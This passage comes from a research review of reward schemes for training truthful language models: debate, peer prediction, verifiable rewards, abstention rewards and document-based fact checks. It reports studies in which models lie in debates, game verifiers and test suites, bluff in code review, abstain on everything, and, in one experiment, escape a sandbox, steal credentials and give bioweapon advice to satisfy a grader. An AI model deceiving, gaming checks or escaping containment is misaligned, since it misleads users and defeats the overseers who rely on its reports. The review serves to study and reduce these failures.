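Bob's behavior is troubling because the reward overrode the instruction to be honest. Bob's standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions and to put the truth before winning. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. With the weakened judge, Bob made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem.

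Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider debate to be working correctly even if Bob lies, because a developer would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defense attorney. But Alice and Bob are the same network, so the model that users would receive has also been trained in a role where lying can earn a reward. Nobody tested whether this makes its ordinary answers less honest. Training Bob as a separate model would reduce the risk but use more memory.

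In another test, the team told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overcame this instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. This is encouraging, but training with the judge alone had the same result, and a prompt is much easier to override than a learned habit of deception.

All the accuracy figures are for final answers to math problems. They do not show whether the model became more truthful about other subjects, or whether it reported what it internally represented as true. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one when a question has no clear right answer. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), tested debate outside math, using questions about long stories. But it assigned each debater a side, often the wrong one, and measured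 whether the judge picked the right answer. It did not test whether the debaters became more truthful when they could choose what to say.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction does without a verdict on whether an answer is true. Economists developed it to get honest reports from people when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models:

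1. Several models answer the same question.
2. A separate model, the predictor, estimates how likely one of these answers is before seeing any of the others.
3. The predictor reads a second model's answer and estimates the probability of the first answer again.
4. The second model's score is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one.
5. The process repeats for all pairs of models, and each answer's scores are added up.
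6. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question form a preference pair, which developers can use for direct preference optimization.

If an answer raises the predicted probability of another answer from 10% to 40%, it scores ln(0.40 / 0.10), or about 1.4. If it misleads the predictor and lowers that probability from 10% to 5%, it scores about −0.7.

The method is meant to work because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess which mistakes others will make, but someone who makes the mistake cannot easily guess the correct solution. Unlike a majority vote, the method gives little reward for repeating a popular error that the predictor already expects, because the repeated answer adds little information.

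The researchers tested whether this reward could repair a model that had learned to deceive. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it on 120,000 preference pairs based on peer prediction scores. The questions came from a collection of about 37,000 in 85 fields, including math, medicine, law and general knowledge. Four copies of Llama supplied the answers, one of them instructed to deceive. The predictor had only 135 million parameters.

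Peer-prediction training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge. This experiment comes closest of those described here to measuring truthful assertion, because it covers many subjects and checks whether the model's answers are true. It does not test honesty directly, since the researchers inferred recovery from accuracy and did not compare the answers with the model's internal representations. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that had not first learned to deceive. The result is therefore evidence that peer prediction can restore accuracy in a model that has learned to deceive, but not that it makes an ordinary successor model more truthful.

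The mathematical guarantee is also narrow. The basic version assumes that all the models share the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another, and that the predictor reports its probabilities honestly. Honest answers are then an equilibrium, meaning that no single model can expect to gain by lying while the others stay honest, and no other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues extended this to models with different beliefs, as long as there are enough models, their beliefs come from the same population, and those beliefs differ only within limits. Neither version rules out several models lying together.

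In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the models were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter predictor did better. Qiu and colleagues argue that a weak predictor relies more on the answers it reads, so a misleading answer does more visible damage to its predictions. But size alone is a poor guide to choosing a predictor. When an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, the 360-million-parameter predictor scored the honest copy higher 78.5% of the time, while a 3-billion-parameter one did so only 44.3% of the time. The researchers suggest testing predictors on a few questions with known answers, so in practice the method still needs some verified answers.

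How well peer prediction scores track accuracy also depends heavily on the subject. The correlation between the two was 0.80 across fields of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, so in general knowledge higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. A correct derivation can help a model predict errors in other solutions, but a correct date gives it little to reason from. Peer prediction is therefore weakest on the kind of isolated facts that are also hard for AI judges to check from memory.

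## Does paying for answers that a program can check keep a model honest?

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers instead of a judge. Confident wording and invented policies have no effect on a program that compares two numbers. In the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, rewards based on true answers led to higher accuracy than rewards based on a judge's verdicts, with or without a critic. But a program checks only part of what a developer wants, and a model may also earn rewards for unchecked claims.

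### What does a check certify?

Developers mainly use these kinds of check:

- Tests run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A failing test proves that the code has a bug, as long as the test itself is right. Passing tests show only that the code works on those inputs.
- A proof checker goes through every step of a formal proof. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, but the formal statement may still not say what the developer meant.
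- A match with a reference answer certifies the model's final answer, not the reasoning behind it.

Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the second. It passes tests with the inputs (1, 2), (3, 5) and (0, 4), but fails with (5, 3). Running more tests makes it more likely that a bug is caught, but a rare bug can still go undetected through many tests. If 1% of inputs trigger a bug, there is a 37% chance that 100 random tests all pass.

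A check can also work as designed and still verify less than the task requires. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) described a set of trains to various models and asked for a general rule that identifies the eastbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tested only whether the answer sorted those trains correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and the open model Olmo 3 sometimes listed the eastbound trains by name instead, or wrote the list in a form that looked like a rule. Models trained without RLVR never did this.

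Those models differ in many other ways, so a second experiment is more convincing. The team trained two copies of the same model with different checkers. Use of the shortcut rose during training with the original checker but stayed near zero with one that renamed the trains before testing the rule.

### How often are checkers wrong?

Developers often build coding tasks from real software projects. The model reads a bug report, writes a fix, and earns a reward if the fix passes a set of hidden tests. Before adding a task to a collection, developers typically confirm only that the original programmer's fix passes the tests and the unfixed code fails them.

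In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a training collection of this kind. They used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to look for errors in the tests, and counted only the errors they could reproduce by running code. On 55% of 2,001 tasks, the tests rejected a reasonable fix, for example because they relied on a function name that wasn't in the bug report. The tests also accepted wrong fixes. Of 1,854 different fixes that passed, 26.1% broke something that had worked before. Two of the researchers reviewed 15 of these fixes, and one agreed with the verdict on 10 and the other on 12, so the true share may be somewhat lower. On the other hand, the team could not determine whether another 37% of the passing fixes were correct.

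The error rate also depends on which model is looking for loopholes. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked two Claude models to write fixes that pass the tests without solving the problem. Sonnet 4, the older model, succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks and Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. A test suite that is safe for training one model may therefore be unsafe for training a later one.

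Wrong fixes also reach real training data. Rajan examined 873 fixes that other researchers had used to train a coding model because they had passed their tests. A Claude model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong, and two other AI reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%. One fix recognized the random numbers the tests used and returned answers from a prepared table. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, mixing in 1% bad demonstrations was enough to lower a model's honesty score. Those demonstrations contained wrong medical advice, so nobody knows whether wrong code does similar harm at these rates.

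Stricter tests can reject correct answers. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the tests of a popular coding benchmark. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had previously passed. But on 53 of the 500 tasks, the first version of the new tests depended on details of the reference fix, so the developers had to revise or remove them.

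### Do wrong passes harm the successor?

Random mistakes by the checker seem to do little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs in which the reward was randomly wrong at various rates. With 5% of wrong answers accepted and 5% of right ones rejected, the model's peak score on unit tests was 0.892. With both rates at 30%, it was 0.869. Each setting had only one run, but a small drop is what we would expect if the errors average out.

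Systematic errors in a checker affect training differently from random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to start with it, and accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they learned to write imitation code followed by a made-up result, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. When the checker instead rejected correct answers in a certain format, training only slowed, because the models could learn to avoid that format.

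In contrast, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found almost no harm from the false passes of a real test suite. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks, once with the original three or so tests per task and once with about 105 different ones. On new tasks, the version trained with more tests did only 0.20 percentage points better, and the study ruled out a gap larger than 0.75 points. Nearly half of the false passes the weak tests rewarded were real bugs, so the small difference wasn't due to a lack of errors.

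Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest how both results can be right. Because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, training on one prompt can change its answers to others. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on one prompt and rejects it on all the others, training mostly makes that answer less likely. If the checker accepts it on every prompt, training makes it more likely. They tested this with a tiny model that multiplied single digits. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the probability of giving an accepted answer. This share fell to 2.5% when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one of 64 prompts. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, with results ranging from 2% to 56%, and it rose much further at a higher learning rate.

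This fits the other two studies. Egashira and colleagues' magic word worked on every prompt, while the wrong programs in Zhang's study were specific to their tasks. It is still only a hypothesis for large models, but it gives developers a reason to look for errors that work across many tasks, such as a phrase or format, before fixing errors in single tests.

False rejections can matter even if they only slow training down, because training time is limited. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on either 512 original SWE-Gym tasks or 512 audited ones of similar difficulty. The model trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two sets of new tasks. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the false passes made no detectable difference. Like the other experiments here, this one measured performance on checkable tasks, not honesty.

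Developers can't find false passes by studying the training record alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that even the complete record of answers and rewards can leave a model's true accuracy undetermined. The paper's correction method needs correctness labels from an audit of some of the answers.

### When does bluffing pay?

Sometimes a program can check only one of the two verdicts a model might give. Suppose a developer trains a model to review functions and label each one "buggy" or "correct". The model can support a "buggy" label with an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure, but no test can confirm that a function is correct. A successor model may learn from labels like these, so a reviewer that approves everything would introduce systematic error.

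*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies when training produces such a reviewer. In its setup, the model earns a reward of b for answering "correct", whether or not the program has a bug. It earns r for answering "buggy" if it also gives an input that exposes the bug, and nothing otherwise. On a buggy program, the model can bluff by answering "correct" and earn b, or try to expose the bug, which works with probability p and earns pr on average.

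The training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws n answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If k of the n answers are attempts and the rest are bluffs, the expected average is

(k × pr + (n − k) × b) / n

Subtracting this from the expected reward of each kind of answer gives

attempt: (n − k)/n × (pr − b)

bluff: k/n × (b − pr)

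In any group with both kinds of answer, training therefore favors attempts if pr > b, or equivalently r/b > 1/p. A 3-billion-parameter coding model in the study had p = 0.735, so the reward for exposing a bug (r) had to be more than about 1.36 times the reward for saying "correct" (b). With b at 0.3, r had to be above 0.41. When r was 0.388, the average reward for an attempt was 0.285, slightly less than the 0.3 for a bluff. The model had called 66% of buggy programs buggy before this training, but within 20 steps it called none of them buggy.

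This calculation leaves out the correct programs. On those, "correct" is the right answer and earns b, while "buggy" earns nothing, so training pushes the model toward "correct". Because one network handles both kinds of program, part of this push carries over to the buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov derive the condition for a training step to favor attempts, assuming small steps and replacing the interactions between individual programs with averages:

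p̃ × r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b)

- p̃ is the success rate of attempts, with more weight on programs where the model still gives both verdicts.
- W_o and W_t measure how undecided the model is on correct and buggy programs. Each is the sum of h(1 − h), where h is the probability of saying "buggy". A program on which the model always gives the same verdict adds nothing, because GRPO then has no two verdicts to compare.
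- c is what the model loses by calling a correct program buggy. Here it equals b.
- s is how strongly training on correct programs affects the verdict on buggy ones, compared with training on other buggy programs.

At the start of training, κ was close to 1 for the coding model, so attempts needed a pr/b of about 2.1 to become more common immediately. As the model becomes sure about the correct programs, W_o shrinks, κ falls, and the threshold drops toward 1. A run with a pr/b between 1 and 2.1 should therefore get worse at first and then recover.

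If the reward for saying "buggy" about buggy programs is too large, the model makes the opposite error and calls correct programs buggy. The measured values put the limit at a pr/b of about 2.2. The table shows the coding model's results after 100 steps.

| pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | All verdicts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before RL | 66% | 80% | 73% |
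| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 77% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 69% |

The run at a ratio of 1.25 shows the dip. At step 30 the model flagged none of the buggy programs, and it was still recovering when training ended. A developer who stopped the run early would have concluded that the reward didn't work. When the researchers trained at the same ratio on buggy programs only, the dip disappeared, but by step 30 the model flagged every correct program as buggy.

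Bottman and Oblomkov label the first column of results "honesty", but in this report's terms it measures truthfulness on half of the test. The last column averages both halves. Even the best ratio improved that average by less than four points, so for this model, choosing the ratio well mostly prevented damage.

### How the check changes the outcome

The researchers used logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules, to find out what effect the check itself has. The model decides whether a goal follows from the facts. It can say "derivable" and give a proof, or say "underivable" and list everything that does follow. A program can check both answers, but the researchers deliberately gave a reward of 0.6 for "derivable" without a valid proof, to imitate code review, where a program can't check the answer "correct".

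They compared this checker with a lottery that rewarded "underivable" at random, as often as the starting model's attempts succeeded, so the average reward was the same at first. At a pr/b of 0.95, the share of underivable puzzles that the model called underivable fell sharply in all four checker runs, to 6% in one, but recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160. In all four lottery runs, that share ended at 1% or less.

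The checker rewards only attempts that work, so the model gets better at them. Its success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, which raised pr/b from 0.95 to about 1.06. The lottery rewards good and bad attempts alike, so it gives the model no reason to improve. The race in the paper's title is between attempts becoming good enough and bluffs replacing them. At a pr/b of 0.80, bluffs replaced attempts even with the checker, and at 0.93, one of two runs recovered to above 60% within 100 steps. At 1.07, a lottery run stayed honest too. A high enough pr/b can therefore prevent bluffing without a real check, but the check provides some margin for error.

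The race also suggests that a developer can start with a high reward for checked attempts and lower it once the model's success rate, p, is high enough to keep pr/b above 1 at the lower reward. On harder puzzles, the researchers first trained a model with rewards only for valid proofs and lists, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. At a reward level where the original model's share of honest verdicts had fallen to between 4% and 15%, the improved model's share never fell below 67% in three runs. The researchers did not test this schedule on code. For the coding model, raising p from 0.735 to 0.80 would lower the required r/b from 1.36 to 1.25.

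### Does a bluffing model still know the truth?

Before a model went through reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell derivable from underivable puzzles. They then applied the same probe to ten models that had come to call nearly every puzzle derivable. Given a random puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked the two correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

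This is some of the most direct evidence about honesty in these experiments, because it compares the models' answers with their internal state. But the probe's scores had also shifted, so with its original cutoff it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, as the models did. The models clearly still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle, but they may not have represented "derivable" as false when they said it. A developer using that cutoff to catch bluffing would have missed most of it in many of these models.

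The models in this study had at most 3.8 billion parameters, most training runs lasted 100 to 160 steps, and each code result comes from a single run. The researchers also used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by their spread within the group. They calculate that the standard version, which does, would lower the threshold for one of their models to r = b.

The reward for unchecked verdicts is the most artificial part of the setup. Where a program can check both verdicts, a developer can reward only verdicts that pass the check. Datalog models trained that way gave the honest verdict 90% to 99.5% of the time. In code review, a developer would normally run some tests before rewarding a verdict of "correct". If the tests caught three quarters of the buggy programs, a bluff would earn only b/4 on average, and by the same reasoning the coding model would need an r/b of only about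 0.34. But the model could still bluff on the programs that the tests miss if it learned to recognize them.

### Paying for "I don't know"

An honest model also admits what it does not know. Ordinary rewards, which give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, discourage this because a guess never scores worse than abstaining (answering "I don't know", for example). *TruthRL* (2025) reports that training with this reward quickly reduced abstention to almost zero, and that the model kept abstaining when wrong answers scored −1 and abstentions scored 0.

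If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and an abstention earns a, a model whose answer is right with probability q should answer when

q − λ(1 − q) > a, or q > (a + λ) / (1 + λ)

With a = 0, a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 above 75%.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested several values of a with λ = 1 on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They trained IBM's Granite model with 2 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion.

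| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / "I don't know" | Qwen: right / wrong / "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 45% / 49% / 7% | 65% / 27% / 7% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

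The test had only about 100 questions, so each figure could be off by up to ten points. The first training result is still easy to explain. Each question had four possible answers, so a blind guess was right 25% of the time and earned as much on average as abstaining. Neither model ever abstained.

At the highest reward, Qwen's abstention rate was about 34 percentage points higher than before training. Its right and wrong answers each fell by 17 points, so it lost about one right answer for every wrong answer it avoided. Abstaining at random would have been worse, removing about 24 points of right answers and only 10 points of wrong ones.

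Granite abstained on everything, so it made no false statements about medicine. But it was not honest, because it claimed not to know things that it had answered correctly before. Bottman and Oblomkov's threshold fits the difference between Granite and Qwen. Adding 1 to every payoff changes nothing for GRPO, and it makes the reward r = 2 for a right answer and a guaranteed b = 1.3 for "I don't know". When the models answered, the share of right answers, p, was 48% for Granite and 71% for Qwen, so pr/b was 0.74 for Granite and 1.09 for Qwen.

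Bottman and Oblomkov ran a similar test on grade-school math with a model that was right 70% of the time. When abstaining earns no reward or penalty, a model with accuracy p should get the same average reward from answering as from abstaining if the penalty for a wrong answer is λ = p/(1 − p), or about 2.3 here. At a quarter of this threshold, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems. At four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in eight out of eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the threshold, it kept answering 94% of the problems, because its accuracy rose quickly enough for answering to earn a positive reward on average.

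*KARL* (2026) explains why models can get stuck abstaining early in training. When a group of responses to a hard question contains only wrong answers and abstentions, GRPO always favors the abstentions. If the model eventually abstains every time, all the responses in a group get the same reward and the model can't learn from them. A developer may therefore do better to raise the penalty for wrong answers gradually as accuracy improves.

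The opposite problem arises when a model never abstains, because GRPO then has no abstentions to reinforce. On open-ended math problems, Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training, and reinforcement learning alone did not change that. Jha and colleagues then added a first stage that trained it to give this answer to a random 30% of questions. After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the math problems, and its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%. But it had not learned to choose the right problems to abstain on. It was right on only 57% of the problems it answered, compared with 66% for the model that had skipped the first stage and always answered.

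Results seem better when the reward depends on retrieved documents. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that a model trained this way abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one factual test, mostly those it would otherwise have got wrong.

### Does this carry over to questions that nobody can check?

A developer who trains a model on math and code hopes it will also become more careful about history or medicine, but none of these experiments measured whether it does. There is more evidence that the wrong habits can spread to other subjects.

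*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning became less willing to refuse questions that have no answer. Ordinary math training always rewards a definite answer, so the model never practices refusing. Adding artificial math problems that cannot be solved, where the right response is to refuse, reduced this effect. This precaution takes little effort because the developer makes the problems unsolvable on purpose and already knows the correct response.

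A checker with exploitable errors may cause more serious trouble. In 2025, Anthropic showed that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ways, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) extended this work at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments that they knew were exploitable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorized attacks.

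This experiment deliberately left the loopholes open, and it measured harmful actions more than false statements. The most relevant finding for honesty is that the model seemed well behaved in tests that had neither a visible grader nor a way to earn reward by misbehaving. Ordinary questions from users usually have no visible grader either, so much of the model's everyday behavior may have been unaffected. But if a developer later has an AI judge score the model's answers to questions that can't be checked, the model again faces a grader, and this one cannot verify what it says. An honesty test that doesn't resemble grading could miss any dishonesty that results.

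## Does checking claims against retrieved documents make a model more truthful?

A program can't test a biography or medical advice the way it can test code, but documents cover much of what such answers claim. A developer can retrieve those documents and reward answers that agree with them. This gives the judge information beyond what it memorized in training, which matters because different models often get the same facts wrong.

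### From claims to a reward

The usual method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each a single statement that could be true or false. "The steel bridge opened in 1932" contains one claim about the material and one about the date.
2. A search tool retrieves passages related to each claim.
3. A judge reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
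4. A formula turns the verdicts into a reward for reinforcement learning.

The verdict in step 3 is itself an AI label, so the judge's mistakes can still reach the successor.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate these labels are. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims without seeing the verdicts of VeriScore, a tool that extracts claims and checks them against web search results. VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84% of the claims. Where the two researchers agreed with each other, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on these verdicts would therefore seldom favor an unsupported claim but often penalize a supported one.

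The choice of documents also matters. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers. A true claim that the documents left out got the same verdict as a false one.

### One answer under different rewards

Suppose an answer about a bridge makes ten claims. The documents support eight of them, contradict the opening date, and don't mention where the engineer was born. The table compares two binary rewards, which can only be 0 or 1, with a graded reward equal to the share of supported claims.

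| Version of the answer | Binary: nothing contradicted | Binary: everything supported | Graded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Without the wrong date | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Without the birthplace | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Without either | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Only one supported claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Original plus ten true but irrelevant claims | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Under the graded reward, the model scores 0.80 despite the wrong date, and it can raise this to 0.90 with padding. Padding does not raise either binary reward. The first binary reward would accept an invented birthplace as long as no document contradicts it. The graded reward and the second binary reward would penalize a true birthplace that the documents omit. An answer that makes one safe claim gets full marks under all three.

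*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead counts the correct claims and subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim, correct or not. If the penalty is 0.3, the original answer scores 8 − 3 = 5, the version without the two bad claims scores 5.6, and the one-claim answer scores only 0.7. This formula no longer rewards brevity, but it does reward padding, giving the last version in the table a score of 12. It also rewards including a doubtful claim whenever that claim has more than a 30% chance of passing.

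### Paying only for answers without contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* tested the first binary reward. For each training prompt, the researchers searched the web in advance and stored up to ten pages. During training, the judge, Qwen3-32B, checked the whole answer for contradictions with the eight most relevant passages. Skipping the claim-splitting step made training two to four times faster. It is also risky because, according to *MARCH* (2026), a judge that sees the question, documents and answer together tends to check the answer's coherence and approve wrong claims.

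A single contradiction reduces the reward to zero because, with partial credit, extra detail or a style the judge scores highly could make up for an error. But a full answer and a brief one earn the same reward if neither contradicts the documents, so the penalty for drifting from the starting model has to keep answers detailed.

In theory, training with this penalty raises the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so long and short passing answers keep their original proportions. But short answers pass more often. If each claim has a 5% chance of contradicting a document, an answer with two claims passes 90% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. A model that initially gave the short answer 20% of the time would then give it about half the time after training. If the penalty is too weak, the model can shift even further toward short answers. In one test,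 the model gave brief, uninformative answers at a penalty strength of 0.001 but not at 0.003. The main run with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used 0.001 without this problem, so developers probably have to find the right strength by trial and error.

That run had the following results. The graded reward here was the share of claims that VeriScore found supported.

| Measure | Before training | Graded reward | Binary reward |
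| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Win rate on general requests (AlpacaEval) | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| Average score on ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

With the binary reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a short-answer test of facts about both famous and obscure subjects, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% and right answers only from about 20% to 18%, because the model abstained on the rest. The model had learned which claims to leave out rather than new facts. When the researchers told it to always guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

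A larger share of the successor's claims were true, which is direct evidence of greater truthfulness. The evaluation also counted unsupported claims as wrong, and their share fell too, which suggests the model was not just replacing contradicted claims with inventions that no document mentions. However, an AI judge did this scoring. The comparison with the graded reward is also imperfect, because the researchers stopped the graded run after 1,000 steps, instead of the usual 2,000, to protect other skills. The model admitted ignorance more often, but this is weaker evidence of honesty because the short-answer test included an explicit instruction to do so when uncertain.

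### Grading the facts in a model's reasoning

Some researchers reward the facts in a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. In Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), *KnowRL*, the reward has three parts:

- Format: 1 for the required layout, −1 otherwise.
- Answer: 2 if it is right, 1 for a refusal, −1 if it is wrong.
- Facts: the share of factual claims in the reasoning that GPT-4o-mini finds supported by a knowledge base.

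The team tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% |
| Format only | 2.0% | 74.0% | 24.0% |
| Format and facts | 2.0% | 80.7% | 17.3% |
| Format and answer | 2.0% | 60.7% | 37.3% |
| All three | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% |

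The full reward cut wrong answers by 20 percentage points, but the entire drop came from refusals. The fact reward contributed little. Without the answer reward, it made wrong answers more common, and adding it to the other two rewards lowered them by only three points (nine questions). On a Chinese version of the test, adding it raised wrong answers from 41% to 58%. These results mainly show the effect of rewarding refusals.

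Li and Ng (2025, *The Hallucination Dilemma*) give each sentence of a model's reasoning a score of 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. They add the average score to a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Their method can also reinforce a supported sentence in a poorly scored solution, or discourage a contradicted sentence in a well-scored one. They trained models on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 math problems. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test of misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Accuracy on HaluEval-QA rose from 48% to 83%, but that test only requires a model to recognize the correct answer.

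These gains are large, but they are measured against the model before any of this training, so they include whatever the math problems and the answer reward contributed. Li and Ng also trained a version with only the answer reward, and their method did better than that version on HaluEval-QA. They did not report that comparison for TruthfulQA.

Independent results are less encouraging. Amatya and colleagues reran five published training methods on Llama-3.1-8B, including KnowRL and a graded reward called FactGRPO, and found no substantial gain over the original model. With KnowRL, the share of supported claims in biographies fell from 35% to 28%. With FactGRPO, that share stayed at about 34%, but accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped from 42% to 23%. The team trained each method only once, updated only a small set of added parameters, and ran FactGRPO for a tenth of its published training steps.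 They did not test the binary reward or Li and Ng's method, so those results still need independent confirmation.

### Saying less, copying and padding

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used the stricter binary reward, which requires support for every claim. They subtracted up to 0.2 for answers with little information and used no drift penalty. The table shows the loss of information in claims per answer for Qwen3-4B, with the number of supported claims calculated from the reported accuracy.

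| Task | Claims before | Claims after | Supported before | Supported after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| Biographies | 16.6 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Other long factual answers | 22.6 | 14.7 | 20.3 | 14.3 |

In biographies, where most of the original claims were false, the model's answers became shorter and more informative. On the other two tasks, much of what it dropped had been correct. The share of fully correct biographies rose from 5% to 44%, but the researchers counted refusals as correct, and the trained models refused about 30% of the biography questions.

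The refusals also depended on the prompt. In another experiment, only half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the test prompts left this instruction out, the model never recognized an unanswerable question, because it had learned to follow the instruction rather than to admit ignorance in general.

The team tried two other ways to keep answers informative. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's did not noticeably raise the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims did raise it, but led to the lowest accuracy. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly rewards a model for keeping at least as many pieces of information as before, but a count alone does not distinguish important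 facts from trivial ones.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, therefore gave each question a rubric of points a good answer should cover. Their combined reward gives 0.5 if every factual sentence has support, up to 0.4 for covering the rubric, and 0.1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's.

| Reward (Qwen3-4B) | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences |
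| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

The combined reward improved both measures but lost most of the gain in support. An answer that covers every point but contains a false claim can earn 0.5, as much as a fully supported answer that covers none. AI models also wrote the rubrics, so a mistaken rubric could reward the successor for including a falsehood.

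A model that can see the documents its claims are checked against can copy from them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the supplied passages supported. The reward rose from 87% to 99%, but the share of copied text rose from 39% to 73%, and answers shrank from 74 words to 14. The rate at which they contained the correct short answers fell from 46% to 28%. A drift penalty stopped the increase in copying, but refusals more than doubled. A penalty on copying led the model to refuse 65% of the questions.

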